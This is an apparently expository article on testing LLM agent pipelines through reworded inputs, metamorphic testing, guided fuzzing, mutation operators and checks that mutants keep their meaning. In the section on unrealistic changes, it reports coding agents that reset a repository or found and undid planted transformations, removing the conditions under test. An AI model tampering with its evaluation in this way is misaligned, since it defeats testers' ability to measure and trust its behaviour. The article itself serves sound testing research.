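# Testing LLM agent pipelines with reworded inputs and guided search

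## Agent pipelines and the idea of testing them by rewording

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text that produces text in response to a request. An LLM agent pipeline completes a request by making several calls to an LLM, each with its own role, and passing work between them. Many pipelines also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, or a memory that lasts between calls. Developers build these pipelines to write software, handle customer requests and look up information.

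One way to test such a pipeline is to make the same request in different words. People phrase requests differently, and a pipeline that handles one phrasing should also handle another with the same meaning.

### A coding pipeline and two ways of asking

A coding pipeline might have three agents: a planner, a coder and a tester. A user types "return the n-th Fibonacci number", where each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. The planner breaks the request into requirements and logical steps. Here, the steps are to handle the smallest values of n first, then keep adding. The coder writes a program from that plan. The tester writes test cases, runs the program on them and reports the results. If the program fails, the report goes back to the coder, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the computing budget runs out. All three agents usually run on the same model and differ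 only in their instructions.

The example comes from *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* by Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), which first appeared in October 2025 as *Testing and Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems for Robust Code Generation*. They reworded programming problems that three coding pipelines had already solved, looked for rewordings that made the pipelines fail, traced the failures to particular agents and tried a repair.

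Now suppose the user types "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence" instead. PairCoder, one of the three pipelines in the study, wrote correct code for the first wording and failed on the second. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to an edge case, meaning an input at the boundary of what the program must handle. The most likely one seems to be the start of the sequence. Some textbooks begin it with 0 and others with 1, and "the n-th number in the sequence" might lead a planner to count items from the front of a list. If so, the two requests differ slightly in meaning, and checking whether a rewording kept the meaning is a recurring problem in this kind of testing.

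The tester may not catch the mistake. If it works from the same misreading as the coder, its test will expect the wrong answer, and the incorrect program will pass.

### Why ordinary tests fall short

An ordinary software test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. Software engineers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is correct. The oracle can be a list of known answers, a suite of tests, a check on the state of a database after the run, or a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. The problem is much older than LLMs. If a program returns a route as the shortest through a large network, it is easy to check that the route exists, but checking that no shorter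 one exists means solving the whole problem again.

LLM software makes this worse in several ways. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) names four properties: outputs are open-ended, one input can have many valid responses, behaviour depends heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs. Two people labelling the results may disagree about what a correct response looks like. Labelling by hand is also too slow for the number of tests needed. Because failures can be sparse and subtle, Terragni argues that real confidence often requires testing on millions of inputs.

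Code is easier to check than many other kinds of output because one can run it. Comparing a new program's text with a reference answer reveals little, since a correct Fibonacci program might use a loop, a recursion or a closed formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, presents a benchmark that runs the programs instead. It has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes the tests for its problem. This method requires tests written in advance, which a developer typing a new request into a coding pipeline generally does not have.

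A pipeline can also produce different results when it is run again on the same input. Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero does not guarantee repeatable results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times at temperature zero, on the models that allow the setting, and found that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it every time. They attribute the remaining variation to factors such as floating-point rounding and server load. A single failed run on the second Fibonacci wording is therefore weak evidence that the rewording caused the failure, because the pipeline might also have failed if it had been run again on the first wording.

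### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Metamorphic testing gets around the missing answer by comparing two runs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* as a way to build new tests from ones that had passed. They suggested assuming that the program still has a bug and using the passed test to design the next one, whereas testers usually lose interest in a test once the program passes it.

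A tester can check the shortest-route program by swapping the start and the destination. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions. If the program returns 34 in one direction and 29 in the other, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the correct distance.

Their binary search example shows how a correct answer can hide a bug. A program searches for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports position 6. The tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither is in the list. One line of the program skips an element every time the search moves to the right, which happened not to affect the search for 25.

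A metamorphic relation is the stated link between a change to the input and its expected effect on the output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a necessary property of the intended function, over two or more inputs and their outputs. Because the property is necessary, a deterministic program that breaks the relation has a fault. But a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong, for instance by giving the same wrong distance in both directions.

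For the coding pipeline, the relation is that requests with the same meaning should produce programs that behave the same. Pipelines that act on the world instead of writing code need a different comparison. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares end states, so two phrasings of a request to book a meeting should leave the same meeting in the calendar, regardless of the steps the agent took or what it wrote to the user.

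How much a tester learns from a rewording depends on whether a reference answer exists. Without one, if two Fibonacci programs disagree, the tester knows that at least one doesn't do what the user meant, but not which. If the original problem came with a test suite, the suite also applies to the reworded version, because a change that preserves the meaning doesn't change which programs are correct. Lyu and colleagues use benchmark problems that come with tests. The method is attractive in both cases because a person has to think of the relation only once, and a computer can then generate as many pairs of requests as the budget allows.

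### Fuzzing

Metamorphic testing gives a way to recognise a failure, but not a way to choose which of the many possible rewordings to try. The method for choosing them comes from fuzzing, the automatic generation of large numbers of test inputs.

Fuzzing began during a storm, when Barton Miller was logged in from home over a phone line and noise on the line kept inserting stray characters into his commands (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*). He was surprised that the noise crashed programs. He turned the idea into a student project and, as he recalls in his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, chose the name "fuzz" to suggest random, unstructured data. Two of the three groups that took on the project got no crashes. The third fed streams of random characters to almost 90 standard utilities on seven versions of Unix, and crashed or hung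 between 25 and 33 percent of the programs on each version.

That original version used a very crude oracle, in which a program failed only if it crashed or ran forever. This approach does not transfer well to a coding pipeline, because random characters as input have no right answer to check against, and the failure of interest is a program that runs normally but returns the wrong number.

Later fuzzers start from real inputs and change them a little at a time, using what happened in earlier runs to decide what to try next. The version that Lyu and colleagues built for coding pipelines goes like this:

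1. Fill a pool with seeds, which are problems the pipeline already solves.
2. Pick a seed and have an LLM reword it. The reworded problem is called a mutant.
3. Run the pipeline on the mutant ten times and check each resulting program against the tests of the original problem.
4. If all ten runs fail, record a failure and stop working on that branch.
5. Otherwise, score how much the mutant disturbed the pipeline, and put it in the pool for further rewording if the score is above zero.
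6. Stop when the budget, 10,000 queries in their study, is gone or the pool is empty.

Step 5 provides the feedback by using a phrasing that slightly disrupts the pipeline as the starting point for one that might disrupt it completely. Without this step, the procedure would be random rewording with a good checker.

A fuzzing run that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a remark by Edsger Dijkstra to say that fuzzing can show that vulnerabilities are present, but never that they are absent. Any statistical guarantee drawn from such a run also covers only the kinds of failure that the oracle can detect. For a coding pipeline, a wrong program that passes the test suite does not count as a failure.

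### Accuracy, stability and attack

Stability under rewording is easy to confuse with accuracy and security. Accuracy is the share of tasks a pipeline gets right. Stability under rewording is whether it still gets them right when a well-meaning user phrases the same request differently. Security is whether an attacker can make it misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) also lists adversarial robustness and consistency under paraphrase as separate strands of research.

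Rabanser and colleagues also keep the three apart. They exclude deliberate attacks from their study and measure what they call prompt robustness. In their example, an agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. They divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the original ones and cap the result at 1. A hypothetical pipeline that solves 60 of 100 tasks as first written and 57 after rewording would score 0.95, while one that solves 90 and then 72 would score 0.80. The second pipeline is less stable, but it solves more tasks with either wording.

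The ratio can hide failures, though. If rewording breaks ten tasks and happens to fix ten others, the total stays the same and the score is a perfect 1. Lyu and colleagues catch these failures by starting from tasks the pipeline already solves and following each one separately.

Guided search slightly blurs the line between stability and security, since it looks for failures much as an attacker would. Unlike an attacker's inputs, though, every mutant is supposed to be a request that an ordinary person could have written in good faith. But ordinary people don't search for wordings that fail, so the share of problems for which the search eventually finds one is not the failure rate that users will see.

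### Counting successes over several runs

Because runs vary, researchers need to score a pipeline over several attempts at the same task. The usual measure for code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose the pipeline runs five times on the Fibonacci request and two of the five programs pass the tests. Then pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. For pass@2, imagine drawing two of the five programs at random. There are ten possible pairs, and three of them contain no passing program, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. In general, with n runs of which c pass, the estimate from Chen and colleagues at OpenAI is

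$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all the problems in the benchmark. The fraction is the share of k-sized draws in which nothing passes.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. In the small example, this shortcut gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, which is too low. The gap shrinks with more runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pass@10 as about 0.94 when 50 of 200 programs pass. This is the shortcut's answer, while the unbiased formula gives 0.948.

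Lyu and colleagues report pass@10 because it smooths over occasional random failures, but it is also a very forgiving measure. Suppose a rewording cuts the chance of success on a single run from 0.9 to 0.3. Pass@10 only drops from almost 1 to 0.97, while a developer who runs the pipeline once now has a 70% chance of failure. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k is the score of someone who makes k attempts and has an oracle to pick the best one. A developer with a new request has no such oracle. For agents that act without anyone checking, some researchers instead report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. At a success rate of 0.9 per run, pass^10 is only about 0.35.

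## Ways of changing the input

The fuzzing loop described earlier has an LLM reword a seed, which it can do in many ways. A mutation operator is a rule, or an instruction to an LLM, that turns an input into a changed version of it. A tester can apply an operator to the user's request, or keep the request the same and change other inputs the agent reads, including the names and descriptions of its tools, the source code it has to edit, and records from earlier conversations.

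### Rewording the request

Lyu and colleagues use four operators that work on whole sentences, each a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows them applied to an invented request: "Given a list of numbers, return the largest even one. If there is none, return −1."

| Operator | What GPT-4o has to do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Rewrite a sentence in other words | "From a list of numbers, give back the biggest one that is even. If there is none, return −1." |
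| Insert | Add a sentence at the end, based on what the description already contains | "Given a list of numbers, return the largest even one. If there is none, return −1. The result is always a single number." |
| Expand | Spread one sentence over two | "You are given a list of numbers. Return the largest even one. If there is none, return −1." |
| Condense | Join two consecutive sentences | "Given a list of numbers, return the largest even one, or −1 if there is none." |

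Expand and Condense change how prominent each piece of information is while barely changing the vocabulary. That could matter to a planner that has to break the request into requirements. In the condensed version, for example, the −1 case shrinks from its own sentence to half a clause.

Insert looks like the riskiest of the four, because it has to add a sentence without adding a condition. "The list is never empty" does add a condition, although it sounds as harmless as the sentence in the table. With it, the program no longer has to handle an empty list, but the original tests might still check that case.

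At each step, the search picks one of the four operators at random. After a few steps, the wording can be far from the original, even if each change was small.

### Typos, spacing and layout

Other operators keep the sentences but change their surface form. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 text changes in 11 families, including typos, letter case, line wrapping, date formats, and stray spaces or quotation marks around the text. One operator turns "What is the capital of France" into "What Is The Capital Of France". Another family adds an opening line that expresses urgency or emotion. A control returns the text unchanged.

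Edits such as typos and extra spaces can affect an LLM's output because the model reads text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. A typo can break a familiar word into several rare tokens, and an extra space at the start shifts the position of everything after it.

Tran lists twelve multiple-choice questions on which an edit of this kind turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Some edits only doubled a space. Others replaced a word with one that people often confuse with it, and the answer changed even though the number of tokens stayed the same. Because the cases are hand-picked, they don't show how often such flips happen, and Tran makes no claim about which property of the text causes them.

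### Names of tools

An agent uses a tool by writing its name in a fixed format. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, change only the tools' names. For example, "click" becomes "press" in a simulated web shop, and "go to" becomes "navigate to" in a simulated household. A harsher version replaces the names with meaningless tokens. In both versions, each tool keeps its written description and works as before, so an agent that reads the instructions has all the information it needs.

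Renaming tools is mainly useful for testing agents that developers have trained further on recorded runs of a stronger model. Training and testing often use the same tool names, so a high score could mean either that the agent has learned what the tools do or that it has memorised which strings to write. Changing the names helps to distinguish the two.

AgentLM-70B, a model with this kind of training, scored 50.2 in the web shop with the original names, 2.33 with synonyms and 0 with meaningless tokens. GPT-3.5, which the study classes as an agent without such training, scored 46 with the original names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with meaningless tokens. Some of the trained agents kept writing "click" even after an error message told them that "click" was invalid and that they should use "press".

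GPT-5-mini, also in the group without the special training, does not fully fit this contrast. It scored 36.2 in the same shop with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with meaningless tokens. Meaningless tokens can therefore lower an agent's score even when it has not memorised the old names, so synonyms seem to be the fairer test.

Gu and colleagues also measured the preference for old names directly, by offering both names for every tool and counting which one the agent used. Over K tasks, they define interface reliance as

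$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

The measure is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the ratio of old-name calls to new-name calls, with 1 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. If an agent calls the old names nine times in a task and never calls the new ones, the ratio for that task is 10. Everything was run twice, once with the order of the names reversed, in case agents prefer whichever comes first.

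AgentLM-70B scored 9.91 on the household tasks, a strong preference for the old names. In the web shop, where its results had collapsed, it scored 0.93. A value near 1 can mean that the agent had no preference or that it hardly called the tools under either name. Memorised names may still partly explain the collapse, but this measure doesn't confirm it.

### Source code

A coding agent that repairs existing software has to read a whole repository as well as a description of the bug. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the bug description unchanged and rewrites the repository, using 14 transformations that shouldn't change what the program does. The first nine in the table rewrite existing code, and the last five add code that has no effect. The table's examples are simplified.

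| Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two branches of a condition | `x() if a else y()` | `y() if not (a) else x()` |
| Rewrite a for loop | `for x in xs: f(x)` | a `while True` loop that fetches each item with `next()` |
| Split a compound condition | `if a and b: f()` | `if a:` with `if b: f()` nested inside it |
| Swap a comparison | `a < b` | `b > a` |
| Unroll a while loop | `while a: f()` | the first pass written out separately, followed by the loop |
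| Add a double negation | `if a: f()` | `if not not (a): f()` |
| Reorder operands | `2 * n` | `n * 2` |
| Rename a local variable | `result = 0` | `outcome = 0` |
| Split a string | `"timeout"` | `"time" + "out"` |
| Add a condition that is always true | `f()` | `if 3 > 2: f()` |
| Add a redundant error handler | `f()` | `f()` inside a handler that passes every error on |
| Add dead code | `f()` | `if False: unused = 0`, then `f()` |
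| Add an unread string | `f()` | `note = "timeout"`, then `f()` |
| Add a dead method | a class | the same class with an extra method whose body never runs |

Developers make some of these changes routinely, such as swapping the branches of a condition. Others, such as splitting "timeout" into "time" + "out", are stress tests, since few people would write code that way. The unread strings and dead methods can also act as decoys. An LLM picks terms from the bug description and the tool inserts them in this unused code, so an agent that searches the repository for those terms gets false leads.

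The hard part is knowing where each change is safe. Swapping the two sides of an addition is safe for numbers, but it changes the result when the addition joins two pieces of text. The tool swaps them only when it can infer that both sides have a suitable type. Even code that never runs can affect a program's behavior, because some programs inspect their own variables or methods.

To check their rules, Mahmud and colleagues applied each transformation everywhere it was allowed in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total. No test result changed. Reworded English can't be checked this directly, so it is harder to tell whether a rewording kept the meaning.

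### Stored memory

Some agents keep records from earlier conversations and look them up when a new request comes in. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents with a tool called U-Fuzz, which can change the stored records while keeping the request fixed.

Suppose the memory contains "Emma lives in Chicago" and the question is "Where does Emma live?" After an update adds "Emma now lives in Seattle", the agent should answer Seattle, though the Chicago record may stay in the memory as history. A deletion removes the Chicago record, and if the memory has no other record of where Emma lives, the agent should no longer give an answer. An unrelated change adds "Bob prefers skiing", which should not change the answer about Emma.

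The original and the changed version each run on a separate copy of the memory, because asking the agent a question can cause it to store something. U-Fuzz also has to confirm that an update or deletion took place, which it does through the memory system's own interface or logs. Asking the agent whether it remembers the new fact would be circular, since its use of memory is what is being tested.

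When the retrieved records are visible, U-Fuzz counts an update as failed if the old record ranks above the new one. This can happen even when the agent answers correctly, so not every failure in the study is a wrong answer that a user would see.

### Changes that should change the answer

Unlike the earlier operators, updates and deletions change the correct answer along with the input. U-Fuzz can also change the correct answer by changing the question. If "Where does Emma live?" becomes "Where does Bob live?", the agent should switch to Bob's record. If "Who owns Project Orion?" becomes "What is Project Orion's budget code?" and the memory holds no such code, the agent should decline to guess. The project is fictional, so the model can't have learned the code in training.

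These tests catch failures that rewording misses. For example, an agent that replies "Chicago" to every question would pass a suite that only checks whether answers stay the same under rewording. It would fail the question about Bob, provided that Bob lives somewhere else.

An agent that always replies "I don't know" also passes every rewording test and the budget code test, and fails only on questions with known answers. An agent that looks up stored facts correctly but makes up missing ones fails only when the information is absent, so a good suite needs all of these tests.

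The drawback is that the tester has to know where Bob lives and can't just compare two answers. U-Fuzz works out the new answer from a record of where each stored fact came from.

Lyu and colleagues use only meaning-preserving operators. Checking only that the output stays the same under these operators would miss a pipeline that returned the same program for every request, but their benchmark tests would catch it because it would solve almost none of the problems.

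Changing the target of the question was also effective. When Meng and colleagues removed operators from U-Fuzz one at a time, they found that this one contributed the most among those that change the question. They say this is because it reaches parts of the memory that rewording the same question does not.

A tester can also find gaps in a suite by breaking the pipeline on purpose. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines operators that damage an agent's prompt, tools, model or context window (the text the model can take in at once). A test suite's score is the share of damaged agents it detects. For instance, a suite made only of rewordings might not detect that the user's question had been deleted from the prompt.

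### Rules or a language model

Fixed rules generate most of the typos and code changes above, while an LLM writes the sentence-level rewordings, and the two methods fail in different ways.

A rule makes the same change every time, whether or not it suits the sentence. For example, a rule that drops short, common words would reverse the meaning of "do not delete my files" if "not" were on its list. Lyu and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because they expected it to stray from the original meaning less often than rules do, and partly because its sentences read naturally.

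An LLM doesn't always make the change it was asked to make. In one of Tran's examples, an LLM turned "What is the capital of France" into a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". A second LLM, acting as the judge, accepted that the two had the same meaning.

Fluent rewordings may also differ from what users write. People leave sentences unfinished and paste in half an error message. If one model writes all the mutants, the suite mostly reflects that model's style of wording. In a third of the configurations that Lyu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o both wrote the rewordings and ran the pipeline. This may have made the rewordings easier for it to handle, though the study didn't test that.

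Rule-based operators are clearly more reproducible than those that call an LLM. Tran ran 63 rule-based operators repeatedly with fixed random settings and got identical output every time. The 16 operators that call an LLM are not guaranteed to repeat their output, but a study can work around this by publishing the mutants.

Rules are also much faster, with a median of 23.8 microseconds per change in Tran's measurements, and they avoid the cost of calling a model. These savings matter less for an agent pipeline, because the single call that writes a mutant takes little time and money compared with the repeated runs that follow it.

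U-Fuzz, by Meng and colleagues, combines the two methods. A program decides what to change and which details must stay the same, such as the person, the attribute and the time period, and an LLM only helps with the wording. The program then extracts those details from the new question and discards the question if any of them changed. This works well for questions with a few clear parts, but it would be harder to apply to a long programming problem, where almost any phrase might affect which programs are correct.

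### Combining changes and setting their strength

Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to explain. U-Fuzz changes either the question or the memory in each comparison, so a difference in behaviour must come from that change or from chance. Mahmud and colleagues instead apply three randomly chosen transformations to each version of a repository. This covers combinations of changes, but a failure alone doesn't show which transformation caused it.

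The order of the changes can also matter. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld". Merging them first would give "Helloworld".

The changes should also resemble ones that occur in practice, or a failure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Tran marks which operators a real user could plausibly reproduce, and leaves out those that hide instructions in the text. The plausible group still includes look-alike characters from other alphabets, because the text reads the same to a person. That seems generous, since few people type them by accident.

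Unrealistic changes can even invalidate the test. When Mahmud and colleagues planted too many decoys, agents often recognised that something was wrong and reset the repository to an earlier state, which removed the changes under test. The researchers therefore capped the number of decoys, but one agent still found the transformations in the latest commit and undid them.

Testing changes of increasing strength would show how much change a pipeline can tolerate before it fails. Mahmud and colleagues have settings that control strength, including how many transformations to apply and what fraction of the eligible places to rewrite. They used one combination of settings, which targeted a median of about 7% of the lines of code. Testing a whole range would have been very expensive, because each combination takes 2,160 runs for every pairing of a model with the software that turns it into an agent.

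It is also hard to predict which changes will lower an agent's score most. On the database tasks of Gu and colleagues, AgentLM-70B's score fell from 42 to 2 when tool names were replaced with synonyms, but only to 13.3 with meaningless names, which look like the harsher change. A pipeline that copes with meaningless names may therefore still fail with synonyms.

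## Deciding whether two requests mean the same

A reworded request is a fair test only if it asks for the same thing as the original. Write C(x) for the set of outputs that count as correct for a request x. Two requests x and x′ are then equivalent when

$$C(x) = C(x')$$

A meaning-preserving change keeps this set the same, but can freely alter tone and word order. A mutant is invalid if the operator that produced it should have preserved the set but changed it.

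The effect of an invalid mutant depends on how the set of correct programs changed. The earlier request was for the largest even number in a list, or −1 if there is none. Adding "the list is never empty" makes more programs correct, so the original tests may raise a false alarm by failing a program that is correct for the mutant. Adding "do not modify the list" makes fewer programs correct. The original tests probably don't check for this, so a program that wrongly reorders the list will pass, and the tester will miss a real failure.

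### Why nobody can check this directly

In arithmetic, a tester can apply a metamorphic relation exactly. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example that x and −x have the same square. There is only one way to turn x into −x, and comparing the two squares requires no judgment.

An instruction such as "replace a word with a synonym" is closer to a guideline than a strict rule. Whether a swap is safe also depends on the task. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "tallest" to "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, while changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may raise the correct sentiment score. Even the building example isn't completely safe, because the highest building could be a hut on a mountain.

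Comparing C(x) with C(x′) would require a formal specification of each request, which is an exact rule for determining whether any possible output is correct. People who type requests in English don't write one. Many requests are also ambiguous, so they have no single set of correct outputs to preserve. Testers therefore rely on substitutes for this comparison.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Testers usually compare two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

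$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Lyu and colleagues compared all their mutants with the original problems this way and got an average of 98.4%.

That number is less reassuring than it looks, because two descriptions can have a high cosine similarity and still ask for different things. Suppose a programming problem is 100 different words long and asks for the words that occur "at least five" times in a text. The mutant changes this to "at most five", so nearly every program that is correct for one is wrong for the other. A crude stand-in for an embedding is a list with a 1 for every word the description contains and a 0 for every other word. The two descriptions share 99 of their 100 words, so their cosine similarity is 0.99. A rewording that keeps the meaning but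 replaces 30 words with synonyms would score only 0.70.

This example is an illustration, not a measurement. Real embedding models handle synonyms far better, and some may separate "least" from "most" more sharply. But an embedding model also has to represent a whole text as one list of numbers, so a single decisive word in a long description may have little effect on that list.

Measurements by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, seem to show this dilution. They made small edits to questions and measured how similar each edited version was to the original. For questions about images, they compared only the questions, and the average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.92. For questions about a text, they included the whole text in the comparison, and the averages were between 0.97 and 0.999. The datasets differ in other ways too, but most of the text compared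 in the second case was unchanged.

Embedding similarity takes little compute to check and can catch gross errors, such as a model that answers a question instead of rewording it. It can't confirm that the rewording preserved a number, a negation or a boundary.

### Human audits

The most direct substitute is to have people read the mutants. Lyu and colleagues checked 500 randomly sampled mutants by hand and judged all but four (99.2%) valid. With so few invalid mutants, the estimated invalid rate of 0.8% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2%.

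The error rate is also an average over four operators, and Insert, the riskiest, may have a higher rate than the others. If each operator had supplied a quarter of the sample and all four errors came from Insert, its error rate would be 4 in 125, or 3.2%.

Human readers can also miss differences in meaning. Someone who has just read the seed knows what the problem asks and may carry that reading over to the mutant. For example, Lyu and colleagues present the two wordings in the Fibonacci pair as identical in meaning, and most readers would probably agree until somebody asks whether the sequence starts with 0 or 1.

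### Judges that are themselves models

An LLM can judge far more pairs than a person can. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to audit a benchmark for tool-calling agents. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reword user requests and the descriptions of tools and their parameters. For typos they used the older GPT-4o-mini, because stronger models tended to silently correct the typos or refuse to add them.

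GPT-5.4, as the judge, scored 196 pairs from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant identical intent and information, and 4 meant a slight loss that wouldn't change the correct tool call. A 3 meant a parameter or constraint had become ambiguous, and anything lower meant the intent had shifted or broken. The average was 5.00 for reworded requests, 4.98 for tool descriptions, 4.94 for typos and 4.72 for parameter descriptions. No pair scored below 3.

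Some of the pairs that scored 3 still look invalid. In one, a parameter's description changed from "standard deviation" to "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that takes the new description literally would send 9 for a standard deviation of 3. In another, the patient "John" became "Jonh" and the doctor became "Dr. Smmith", although the model's instructions prohibited changes to proper nouns. Zhou and colleagues count only scores of 2 or below as a loss of intent, so neither case counts against the benchmark.

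The audit found no bad pair among 50, but the true rate of bad pairs could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The models that wrote the changes and the model that judged them come from the same company, so they might miss the same errors. The audit also has no human ratings to compare with.

Tran reported much worse results for perturber, the catalogue of text changes described earlier. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B served as the judge and compared 313 pairs three times each. It judged the meaning to be the same in every pair from the formatting, normalization and padding families, which include changes to line wrapping, quote style and extra spaces. For word-level edits, which include typos, synonyms, dropped small words and confusions such as "their" for "there", the same-meaning rate was 0.74.

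The 0.74 figure is probably unreliable, because the test material was only six short inputs and the judge makes mistakes in both directions. If the figure were accurate, 26% of the word-level mutants would be invalid, more than thirty times the rate that Lyu and colleagues found for theirs. The judge accepted the faulty rewording, mentioned earlier, of a question about the capital of France. It also often rejected rewritten JSON schemas (formal descriptions of what a data file may contain) that accept exactly the same files as the originals, though there were very few such pairs.

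Tran ran two checks on the judge. The first used changes that deliberately alter the content. The judge labeled only 15% of those pairs as the same, compared with an average of 67% for changes that should preserve meaning, so it can distinguish the two groups but not reliably enough to decide individual cases. The second check was edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. Without it, a high same-meaning rate might only show that the operator barely changed the text. Embedding similarity would have been a poor check because it partly tracks the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.57).

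The wording of the judge's task also matters. Asking whether two texts "mean the same" is vague. Zhou and colleagues get closer to the definition by asking whether the correct tool call would change. For code, the equivalent question is whether any program could be right for one wording and wrong for the other.

### Test suites as a substitute for code

When the changed input is a program, testers can do better. Mahmud and colleagues define a change to code as meaning-preserving if, on every possible input, the changed program returns the same value or raises the same error as the original, has the same visible effects, and stops whenever the original stops.

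Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so they compare test results before and after the change. None of their 14 transformations changed a test result in three large projects. They note that this depends on what the tests cover and doesn't prove equivalence. The tests would miss a change that only matters for inputs they don't use.

They checked each transformation separately instead of rerunning the tests on every altered repository. This is reasonable because if A behaves exactly like B, and B exactly like C, then A behaves exactly like C. Near-equivalence doesn't carry over like this, which matters for the fuzzing loop of Lyu and colleagues because it rewords mutants repeatedly. If each rewording had an independent 0.8% chance of changing the meaning, about 4% of the mutants would be invalid after five rewordings. Their hand-checked sample gives only one average for all mutants,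 so we can't tell from it whether later mutants are invalid more often.

A test suite gives only indirect evidence that a reworded request means the same as the original. If a pipeline writes a program from the reworded request and the program passes the original tests, the new wording at least allows the original reading. The meaning could still have changed. For example, a program written for "the list is never empty" will often handle an empty list anyway, so it can pass the tests even if the original request allowed empty lists.

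### Fixing in advance what must not change

U-Fuzz, the memory tester by Meng and colleagues, avoids much of the guesswork by discarding any reworded question that changes a protected detail. To preserve meaning, a rewording must keep the details listed earlier and must not change whether the memory holds an answer or what that answer is. For example, U-Fuzz can shorten "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" to "Where does Emma live?" because the removed words aren't protected.

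When the wording changes a lot, an additional checker compares the meanings. It can reject a mutant, but its approval alone is not enough to accept one. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable judge, because losing a valid mutant does less harm than accepting a bad one, which can put a false failure in the results. However, a strict filter may discard the more unusual wordings, which may also be the most likely to expose a problem.

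The validator also makes its decision before the agent runs, so that what the agent retrieved, what it answered and whether it failed can't influence the decision. A tester who saw the results would have more reason to look for a flaw in the mutant after a surprising failure than after a pass. Over many mutants, this would remove real failures and make the agent look better than it is. A tester hoping to report many failures might instead keep flawed mutants that the agent failed on.

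### A few invalid mutants can make up many of the failures

Even if an audit finds that 99.2% of all mutants are valid, the share is lower among the failures, which are what a developer reads. An invalid mutant describes a different task from the one the original tests check, so the pipeline usually fails those tests however good it is.

Suppose 0.8% of 10,000 mutants are invalid, the same rate as in the sample of Lyu and colleagues. Suppose also that invalid mutants fail 90% of the time and valid ones 5% of the time, two rates made up for this example. The 80 invalid mutants then produce 72 failures and the 9,920 valid ones produce 496, so about 13% of the 568 failures come from invalid mutants.

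Now suppose a repair cuts the failure rate on valid mutants from 5% to 1%. They now produce about 99 failures, while the invalid mutants still produce 72, because no repair can make a pipeline pass tests for a different request. The invalid share rises to about 42%. In general, if a fraction v of the mutants is invalid, and invalid and valid mutants fail at rates f and g, the share is

$$\frac{v f}{v f + (1-v)\,g}$$

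The result depends heavily on v, and 500 hand-checked mutants give only a rough estimate of v. The table shows the result at both ends of the confidence interval.

| Share of mutants that are invalid | Share of failures that are invalid before the repair | Share after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 15% |
| 0.8% | 13% | 42% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |

So as a pipeline improves, its remaining failures become less informative about it. Invalid mutants also make the improvement look smaller than it is. In the example, the failure rate on valid mutants falls by 80%, but the total number of failures falls by only 70%.

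Somebody therefore has to audit the failures as well as the mutants. In the example, the repaired pipeline has about 171 failures to read, compared with 10,000 mutants. The tester can mix the failed mutants with some that passed, without saying which are which, so that the result doesn't sway the readers. Readers should also see the original tests, because they are judging whether those tests are still right for the new wording.

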